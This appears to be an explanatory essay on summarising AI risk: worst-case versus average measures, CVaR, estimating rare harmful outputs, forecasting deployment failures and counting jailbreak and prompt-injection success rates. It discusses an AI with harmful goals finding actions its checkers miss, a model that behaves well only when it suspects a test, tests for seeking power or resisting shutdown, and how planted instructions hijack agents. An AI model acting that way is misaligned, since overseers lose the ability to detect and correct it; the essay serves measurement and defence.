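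Sunstein defends maximin only in limited circumstances. He starts from Rawls's three conditions: nobody can assign probabilities with confidence, the chooser cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives have outcomes that one could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. In Gardiner's example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the odds would take the second.

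Sunstein points out that policy choices rarely meet the condition about gains. He writes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In his example, maximin would ban a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, even if a loss of that size hardly matters. He therefore suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much must be given up to avoid it.

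He also notes that complete ignorance is rare and that regulators can often give a range of probabilities. Suppose the chance of a $1 billion loss is between 1% and 5%, so the expected loss is between $10 million and $50 million. A precaution that removes the risk is worth buying on any view if it costs less than $10 million. If expected cost is the test, it is not worth buying for more than $50 million, so the choice between averaging and caution matters only for prices in between.

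### When adversaries respond

Attackers adapt to the defence, so the distribution of attacks depends on it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users searching for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour may have more resources than the developer's testers had. Suppose a filter stops 95% of last year's attacks. If attackers kept sending the same mix, 5% would get through. Once they learn which attacks succeed, they can send only those, and nearly all will get through until the developer changes the filter.

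An expected-utility calculation could include the attackers' response by giving probabilities to what they will do next. But if the developer expects them to find and use the best attack their resources allow, the calculation gives almost the same answer as a worst case over all the attacks within those resources. The worst case is then simpler because it doesn't require a forecast of the mix of attacks.

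### Worst-case thinking in AI alignment

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for assuming that things will go as badly as possible, and says that people often confuse them.

The worst case is most clearly the right summary when something is working against you. One argument is that if ten smart people check the proposed actions of an AI with harmful goals, the AI will probably find a harmful action that they miss. Even if only a few of its possible actions would be disastrous, that is not reassuring, because the AI is looking for them.

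The training process is different because it may produce a dangerous model but doesn't optimize for one. Developers usually train models by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its errors. If half the models SGD might find were safe, Shlegeris writes, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one. How common dangerous models are therefore matters much more than whether any exist. His argument supports using an average over training runs, combined with a worst case over the actions of any harmful model that results.

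Some of his other reasons concern which problems to work on. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is usually false, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Researchers may also concentrate on the scenarios where their work makes the most difference. If the chance of disaster p follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as alignment research progresses, a little extra progress changes p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, and someone who thinks it likely should work on scenarios that are better than they expect. One commenter replied that a scenario nobody else is working on may deserve attention even if p is far from 50%.

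A pessimistic assumption can be useful for choosing research even if it isn't a forecast. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with separating two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to focus on the possibility that they will. Only an answer to the first can support a claim about how safe a deployed system is.

Commenters on the post also disagreed about whether worst-case goals can be met. One said that worst-case assumptions usually make machine-learning problems impossible, because the "no free lunch" theorem implies that no learning method does well on every possible problem. Another answered that nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but low regret is still a sensible worst-case goal. Regret is how much worse a method did than the best method in some comparison group would have done.

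Suppose a developer has ten filters and an opponent chooses the messages. The opponent may send messages that fool all ten, so no way of combining the filters can guarantee few errors. But if the developer gets feedback after each message, it can guarantee that over a long period it will make nearly as few errors as the best single filter. This guarantee holds against an opponent, but it limits only the developer's regret, which is the number of extra errors it makes compared with the best filter. If all ten filters miss every harmful message, regret is zero even though every harmful message gets through.

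In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions", so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. In such a situation, developers can keep retraining the model on the decisions that come up and correct its mistakes before they do irreversible damage. This approach assumes that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people.

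His formal definition has three quantities. T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that a single decision can change the total utility, and k is the delay, in decisions, before the model can learn from new data. The goal is for the model's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than

a constant × ρ × k × √T

Dividing by T gives an average shortfall per decision of at most a constant × ρ × k / √T. If the constant, ρ and k are all 1, the total shortfall is at most 100 units over 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision. Over a million decisions it is at most 1,000 units, or 0.001 per decision. But if one decision could fall short by a million units, the limit for 10,000 decisions would be 100 million, which is too high to rule out such a shortfall. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for SGD only when the loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, which it isn't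 for neural networks. Christiano still expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

Low-stakes situations can still be dangerous. Christiano describes a world where every big change has to happen in small steps, and conditions get worse through thousands of steps that people don't understand. He calls the other part of the alignment problem "handling catastrophes" and says researchers don't yet know how to formulate it.

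*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The argument works only in low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome. In a high-stakes setting, that condition is false by definition. The claim that the error rate will stay the same throughout deployment also fails, because developers can no longer rely on correcting the model through further training. An average measured before deployment might then not hold afterwards.

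### Why a worst case needs a limited set

A worst case over all possible inputs is not very informative, because some input nearly always causes a failure. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, but they still find failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so all those systems have the same worst case on a pass/fail measure.

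Unless its settings exclude unlikely words, a model that samples its words at random could produce almost any text. Its worst possible output is then as bad as the worst text anyone could write, so the useful quantity is how probable such an output is.

Limiting the attacker's time makes the worst case informative again. AISI reports that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for some types of malicious request. An attacker with unlimited time would succeed against both models, but an attacker with a fixed number of hours may succeed against only one of them.

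If the inputs come from chance or ordinary use, a plausibility limit can serve the same purpose, as in Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic. For example, testers might include every kind of request that appears at least once in a million conversations and leave out rarer ones. That limit would be a mistake if an adversary chooses the inputs. Shlegeris accepts that a harmful action may be very unusual among all possible actions, but an opponent who searches for such actions makes them likely.

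### Quantiles, CVaR and distributionally robust objectives

Several summaries lie between the average and the worst case. A quantile suits a promise about most cases, such as a website's aim to load 99% of its pages within two seconds, when it doesn't matter much how slow the rest are. If the remaining 1% could do serious damage, CVaR, the average over that worst 1%, is a better choice.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three models, two of them also among the eleven, scored each answer for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. *SHARP* combined these scores into one measure of harm with no upper limit, then calculated each model's average over all the prompts and its CVaR, the average over the worst 5% (about 45 prompts). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449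 against 0.463) but a higher CVaR (3.78 against 3.50).

Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages hide large differences in the tail, but their table offers limited support for this. Only two of the eleven models change rank between the two measures. The researchers also warn that some models with similar CVaRs are statistically indistinguishable. CVaR may be more useful here for setting a limit than for ranking. For example, if a buyer accepted only models with a CVaR below 4, five of the eleven would qualify.

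CVaR is harder to estimate than an average because it depends on rare results that a small sample may miss. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) notes that the usual estimate from a finite sample is too low. Suppose an output has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm and otherwise causes none. The true CVaR for the worst 10% is 100. A tester who draws ten outputs and reports the worst one will see a harm of 100 only about 65% of the time, so the estimate averages about 65.

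Testers also have to say which axis they take the worst fraction over. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* compares several ways of encoding the same prompt. Every prompt stays in the calculation if testers take the worst fraction of each prompt's encodings, but if they pool the encodings of all the prompts first, the worst fraction can contain every encoding of a few difficult prompts and none from the other prompts.

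A developer who cares about both typical and extreme results can combine the two measures. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses the formula

(1 − λ) × average + λ × CVaR

where λ runs from 0, for the average alone, to 1, for CVaR alone. For the ten harm scores from 0 to 80 used earlier to compare summaries, the average was 10 and the CVaR for the worst 20% was 47. With λ = 0.5, the combined figure is 28.5.

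Distributionally robust optimisation applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's approach to data. The developer specifies a set of distributions close to the observed one and trains the model to do as well as possible under the worst of them. CVaR is a special case. For example, if ten harm scores are equally likely and an opponent can multiply the probability of any score by up to five, the opponent puts half the probability on each of the two highest scores, 80 and 14, and the average becomes 47. Other sets produce other weights. One common choice gives every outcome some weight, which increases exponentially with the harm.

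The choice of set also determines which changes the model can withstand. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses this method for training language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, where preferences may vary by language, region or period. Some sets only reweight comparisons already in the data, so they cannot represent a group missing from the data. Others allow new examples similar to the existing ones, but the developer must define similarity, and that definition may not match how people judge it. A larger set protects against more changes, but the added caution can make the model less useful on average.

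## Ordinary queries: rare failures that small tests miss

Models A and B both give harmful answers 1% of the time, but model A always gives them on the same one query in a hundred, while model B has a 1% chance of giving one on any query. If people send every query 100 times, about 63% of the queries get at least one harmful answer from model B, compared with 1% from model A. Both models give about the same number of harmful answers in total, but model B's are spread over far more queries.

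A query's failure probability, p, is the chance that one sampled response to it is harmful. Some papers call it the elicitation probability or query risk. It is 0 or 1 for each of model A's queries and 0.01 for all of model B's. Averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over the queries gives the expected share of queries that fail at least once in k tries. For a given average failure probability, this share is highest when all queries have the same p, as in model B.

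Testers can tell the two models apart with little extra work by resending the queries that failed, because model A will fail on all of them again and model B on only about 1%.

Nobody has to attack a model for this to matter. Many people ask the same question, and some ask it again when they dislike the answer. (When someone resends a harmful request on purpose, attack papers count the result as best-of-k ASR.)

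### The same query ten thousand times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how closely real models resemble model B. They sent 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, to five open models. For each query they collected one greedy output, where the model always picks the most probable next token, and 10,000 outputs sampled at temperature 1. A judge model scored every output from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

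| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy output | Queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' safety ranking can also change with the number of outputs per query. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to no more queries than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 outputs per query, it had done so for more queries than Qwen had.

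Judge errors are a serious worry in a test like this. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would, by itself, make 63% of the queries look as if they had failed. This judge seems to have done better. It flagged outputs for only 17.9% of the queries to Olmo-3-7B, so if false alarms were equally likely on every query, their rate was at most about one in 50,000. At that rate, roughly 68% of the queries to Llama-3.1-8B would still have had a genuinely harmful output. This is only a rough check, because the judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of refusal than on another's.

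A failure probability of one in 10,000 matters little to a person who asks once, but a popular product receives a huge number of queries. If it receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the product gives one harmful answer a day on average and has a 63% chance of giving at least one on any given day.

### Importance sampling

Measuring these probabilities by brute force took more than three million outputs per model. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. It works like this for a single query:

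1. Make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often.
2. Sample k outputs from the altered copy and have the judge label each one.
3. For every harmful output x, calculate p(x), the probability that the original model would produce exactly that text, and q(x), the probability that the altered copy would. The weight of the output is p(x)/q(x).
4. Add up the weights of the harmful outputs and divide by k.

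The weights correct for the altered copy's bad behaviour. Let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The expected value of the estimate is

sum over x of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) = sum over x of p(x) × h(x)

and the right-hand side is the original model's failure probability. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every harmful output that the original model could produce.

Suppose the true failure probability is one in 10,000 and the altered copy gives the same harmful answers 20% of the time. Each harmful answer is then 2,000 times more likely from the copy. About 100 of 500 outputs from the copy will be harmful. Each has a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 outputs from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

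In practice the weights vary, and the estimate is reliable only if they don't vary too much. The ideal copy would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the original model does, but nobody can sample from it directly. A copy altered too strongly toward harm produces outputs that the original would almost never produce, and these add very little to the estimate. If the copy also rarely produces a kind of harm that the original does produce, most estimates will be too low and an occasional one will be far too high. Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by blending the altered copy with the original, using a tenth of the queries to choose the blend.

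Their estimates from 1,000 outputs per query mostly agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. They put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times and report that 500 outputs are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tested the method on two models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, using 20 innocent but leading questions for each trait. It did at least as well as ordinary sampling, and helped most where failures were rarest.

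The comparison becomes weak for very rare failures, because brute force is then unreliable too. One harmful output in 10,000 is compatible with a true probability anywhere between about one in 400,000 and one in 1,800. Angell and colleagues left out queries where brute force found no failures. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which the experiment can't confirm. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model.

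### The effect of rewording

People rarely phrase a question exactly as a benchmark does. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries, none of them meant to bypass safeguards. Rewording a query often changed the estimated probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. For a query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of failure was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

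Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates will exaggerate the effect, so a fresh test is more convincing. For each of 100 queries, the researchers drew 100 ordinary outputs for the original wording and 100 for the rewording with the highest estimate. With the rewording, the share of queries with at least one harmful output rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

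Some of the rewordings also make the request milder. In one query, the user admits that disputing a card payment is a way to trick a shop into giving a refund, and the rewording doesn't mention the trick. A model may have good reason to treat the two differently. Even so, a failure probability for one fixed wording is a poor guide to how the model handles the question in general.

What a developer needs is the distribution of failure probabilities over the queries that users will send. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is

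1 − F(τ)^n

If one query in a thousand exceeds τ, a thousand new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the rewordings and accurately predicted the worst failure probabilities among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because the split was random, so most of the "unseen" queries were probably rewordings of questions that also appeared in the first group.

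### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A distribution estimated from 1,000 queries doesn't capture the one query in 100,000 that is worse than all of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such rare failures by extrapolation. They forecast three quantities for n queries at deployment. The last two columns give the values for models A and B when n is 100.

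| Quantity | Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest failure probability among the n queries | 1 with a 63% chance, otherwise 0 | 0.01 |
| Behavior frequency | The share of all queries with a failure probability above a threshold, here 0.5 | 1% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one output | 63%, before anyone knows the queries | 63% |

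Aggregate risk doesn't distinguish the models, because each query gets only one try. It can be high even when no single query is likely to fail, as with model B. A developer could fix model A by finding and blocking the bad queries, but would find nothing to block in model B.

All three forecasts depend on Q(n), the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, testers can read Q(100) off their results directly, and Q(1,000) roughly. To get further, Jones and colleagues turn each failure probability p into a score,

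s = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of a large number of independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance that the maximum exceeds s is

1 − exp(−e^(−(s − μ)/β))

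where μ sets the location and β the spread. When s is large, e^(−(s − μ)/β) is small, and 1 − exp(−ε) is very close to ε for any small ε. The logarithm of the chance is therefore about −(s − μ)/β, which is a straight line in s. The chance that a single query exceeds s follows a line with the same slope, because the highest of m queries is about m times as likely to exceed a large s as one query is.

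Setting the single-query chance to 1/n gives s = μ' + β ln n, where μ' is the adjusted location. The score goes up by a fixed amount each time n grows tenfold. Converting back to probabilities,

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−β)

for some constant c. Every tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor, and the same holds for logarithms to base 10. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They call this the Gumbel-tail method.

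This example forecast uses invented numbers and two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above one in 10,000.

| n | −log10 of Q(n) | Q(n) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
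| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The second column shrinks by a third at each step. At 100,000 queries, the forecast is about 170 times the highest level in the test, so using the test maximum as an estimate for deployment would be far too optimistic.

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk as Q(n), but even a perfect value of Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, because the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. A developer who wants to be 95% sure that no query will exceed the forecast would need to use roughly Q(20n). In the example, that raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to about 9%.

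### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The queries were attempts to get harmful information but didn't adapt to the answers. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 or more. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

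They report errors as average differences between logarithms to base 10, which the table converts into factors.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, typical error | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behavior frequency, typical error | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries, typical error | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

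The last row may matter most to a developer, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The bell curve depends mainly on typical queries, which carry little information about the tail. The Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate, which is usually better than underestimating in a safety forecast.

A 47-fold error is still large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries cut the typical error by a factor of nearly five. A fit to ten points depends heavily on which ten queries happened to be in the test.

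Most of these results use a proxy for harm: the probability that the model writes one particular sentence containing the dangerous fact. This takes little compute but misses every other wording of that fact. For behavior frequency, the researchers used the probability of a key word within that sentence. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 or more outputs per query and counted those that contained the key word anywhere, although an output can contain the word and still be useless. In that experiment, forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for the assumption that the highest failure probability in the test would also be the highest at deployment. When no test query had a failure probability above 0.5 but a deployment query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

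This sampling can itself miss rare failures. A query with a failure probability of 0.1% will produce no failures in 100 outputs about 90% of the time, and testers will then record its failure probability as zero. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which could help. Angell and colleagues present their method partly as a way to replace the fixed sentence with a real estimate of harm.

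In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for jobs such as sales or medical assistance. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer had a typical error of about 14%, compared with 32% for the log-normal method. About 24% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low, compared with roughly 90% of the log-normal ones. A model's choice on such a question may differ from what it would do in a real task.

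These forecasts all assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If users start asking about new things, or a product launches in another country, the line fitted to the old queries may have the wrong height and slope. The rewording results suggest that a change of style alone could cause this. Jones and colleagues recommend collecting test queries from past usage or a small beta test, and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. They did not study changes in the distribution, and their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. A product with billions of queries would need a much longer extrapolation.

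A forecast for n queries also does not limit the worst case over all possible queries, which can be higher than the maximum in any sample. Someone who searches for bad queries may find one that ordinary users would not come across in a billion tries.

### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Importance sampling needs harmful outputs to weight, and a tail forecast needs failure probabilities that testers can measure. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the risk of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. The quantity of interest is

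Pr over x from D [C(M(x)) = 1]

where D is a distribution of inputs, M is the model, and C is a detector that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic.

It is sometimes possible to estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. No realistic amount of computing would find an input that produces a particular code. But anyone who knows how the model works can treat the code as random and estimate the probability of that output at about one in 2^256.

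The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example closer to a safety test, in which the detector returns 1 only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Testers could estimate each condition's probability separately with about three million samples in total, whereas sampling the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18. This shortcut depends on independence. If the three conditions always occur together, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The hard part is therefore finding out from the model's internal workings how the conditions are related.

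One motive for this research is that a model might behave well only when it suspects a test. Such a model should occasionally mistake a test for real use, but perhaps so rarely that testers never see it happen. The Alignment Research Center argues that a rough estimate could still reveal it, because a harmless model would almost never take a complicated catastrophic action by accident. This requires a detector with some chance of recognising the action and a distribution D that includes inputs that trigger it, but a deceptive model might wait for a situation that the testers can't construct.

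Wu and Hilton tested four methods for estimating the probability of rare model outputs, a task they call low-probability estimation. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top choice for the next token. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently, for example from Spanish text or computer code. The researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always find nothing.

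Two of the methods used importance sampling over inputs, favouring those that made the target token more likely. Angell and colleagues instead keep the query fixed and reweight the outputs. The other two methods used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The better of these two splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

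Importance sampling gave the best results, and all four methods beat ordinary sampling, though the simpler activation method only barely did. Wu and Hilton are still more interested in the activation methods, because importance sampling over inputs is a search for failures and will work poorly whenever failures are hard to find. The models and the task were also far simpler than the cases that worry people in practice. The task involved a single output token, and a developer could just filter out a dangerous token.

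Importance sampling's lead is also less certain than it looks. Its estimates were often exactly zero, which the scoring rule penalizes infinitely, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that the adjustment uses the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real deployment. They propose a scoring rule that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

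They also present a new activation method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be the last of six stages, with one in ten of the remaining samples reaching each stage. At each stage the method discards the samples that fall short, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, it did better than the older activation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly as well on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on what the estimate is for, and the method that tends to overestimate may be better for an audit of catastrophic risk.

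The Alignment Research Center has meanwhile turned to simpler networks, where it can prove results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies basic neural networks with random, untrained weights. Its method starts from a formula for the input distribution and calculates how the averages, correlations and some more complex statistics change from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network.

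They tested the new method by estimating the chance that an output exceeds a high threshold, in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. With the same amount of computation, ordinary sampling could process 5,695 inputs, and for probabilities below about one in 5,695 it does worse than guessing zero. The new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it remained more accurate than every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

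The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably low. That is a long way off. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random networks, and they expect that trained ones will require information about how training shaped the weights. Their method also needs a formula for the input distribution, but a developer has only examples of real users' queries.

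## Attackers: success on one try, on many tries and with one reusable attack

Attackers choose what to send, look at the result and try again, so their chance of success depends on how many tries they get and how much of their work they can reuse. Testers have different attack success rates (ASRs) for one try, many tries and one reusable attack, and these can differ greatly even when calculated from the same set of results.

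An attacker's success rates on one try and on many tries can be far apart, as a test of Claude Fable 5.1 shows. The test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the agent operates a computer through its screen. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario.

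| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts and scenarios | 2 of 2,800 attempts | 0.07% |
| Worst scenario, averaged over its attempts | 1 of 200 attempts | 0.5% |
| Best of 200 attempts, averaged over scenarios | 2 of 14 scenarios | 14% |
| Worst case over scenarios and attempts | Any success at all | 100% |

The first figure applies to an attacker who gets one chance, and the third applies to one who can try 200 times before anyone notices. The third is much less precise. With only 14 scenarios, its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 43%, and even that range assumes the scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter.

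### Comparing one try with 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in a published comparison. Huang and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat for their own method and 0.31 for an established one. For their own method, they drew 392 outputs for each harmful request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if the judge classified that output as harmful. For the established method, they drew only one output per request.

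Even an attack that worked on just 0.56% of outputs, equally often for every request, would produce at least one harmful output for 89% of requests if given 392 tries at each. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better. Giving both methods 392 tries would have been fairer.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, with 100 requests and 49 settings for how the model samples its words. One-shot ASR stayed at about 0.2 under most settings, but best-of-49 ASR varied widely because, as with models A and B, some settings spread the same number of harmful outputs over more requests.

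Chouldechova and colleagues also checked how much of a jailbreak's apparent success comes from repetition alone. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline of one attempt at the unmodified request. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, it reached an ASR of 0.83 on Llama 2 7B Chat. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6.

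The 0.83 calls for caution because the two studies used different judges and some of the requests weren't really harmful, as noted earlier. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and current models refuse much more consistently. The result is still a sensible baseline for research on attacks, because a method tested with 50 tries should at least beat 50 tries with no method.

### Judge errors over many tries

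The judge-error formula from Chouldechova and colleagues covers a single try. Repeated tries make the false alarms much more important.

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a particular goal really succeeds. With TPR and FPR again as the judge's true and false positive rates, the formula says that the judge flags an attempt with probability

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

and, if the attempts and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in k tries is

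1 − (1 − q)^k

If a model never gives a harmful answer, p is 0 and q equals the false-positive rate. If that rate is 1%, the model's measured ASR depends only on the number of tries.

| Tries per goal | Goals with a false success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

A judge that misses harmful responses makes the measured ASR too low, but this error matters less with more tries. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of attempts and the judge catches only three quarters of the successes. The measured one-shot ASR is 7.5% instead of 10%, but the best-of-100 ASR is above 99.9% with or without the misses. A judge that makes both kinds of error can therefore understate a model's risk on one try and greatly overstate it on a hundred.

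Real errors are rarely independent. If a judge always misclassifies the same kind of refusal, its false alarms will affect fewer goals than the table suggests, but they may be concentrated in one model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite two judges that often labelled a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but seldom made this mistake with other models. They also mention a judge that flagged outputs with no readable text.

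Best-of-k testing does make these errors easier to fix by hand. Each goal needs only one success, so a reviewer can stop at the first flagged output that is actually harmful. With agents, a program can often check whether the forbidden action took place, instead of relying on the judge's opinion. Anthropic uses such a check in its tests of agents that browse the web.

### Prompt injection results by number of attempts

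Some developers now publish ASRs for different numbers of attempts. The security company Gray Swan built one widely used benchmark with AI developers and two government institutes. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks from entries to public competitions because they worked on several models. Each figure is the attacker's best result in k attempts, averaged over the scenarios. The last column shows the 15-attempt ASR calculated from the one-attempt ASR, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

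| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The measured ASRs rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. Rounding could explain this for Fable 5.1 but not for the other two models. The likely reason is that successes cluster in certain scenarios, where extra attempts add little because one has already worked. Results by environment also suggest clustering. After 15 attempts, the ASR for Fable 5.1 was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. A company that uses the model only to operate computers should plan for the 4.1% rate.

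Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result at 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic notes that those models may or may not have had additional safeguards during the test.

These attacks come from a fixed list, so the result can change when the list does. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The September figure for the same model is 4.8%. By then Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios, and the set-up had changed so that an older model answered some requests. Comparing the July figure for Opus 5 with the September figure for Fable 5.1 would therefore understate the improvement.

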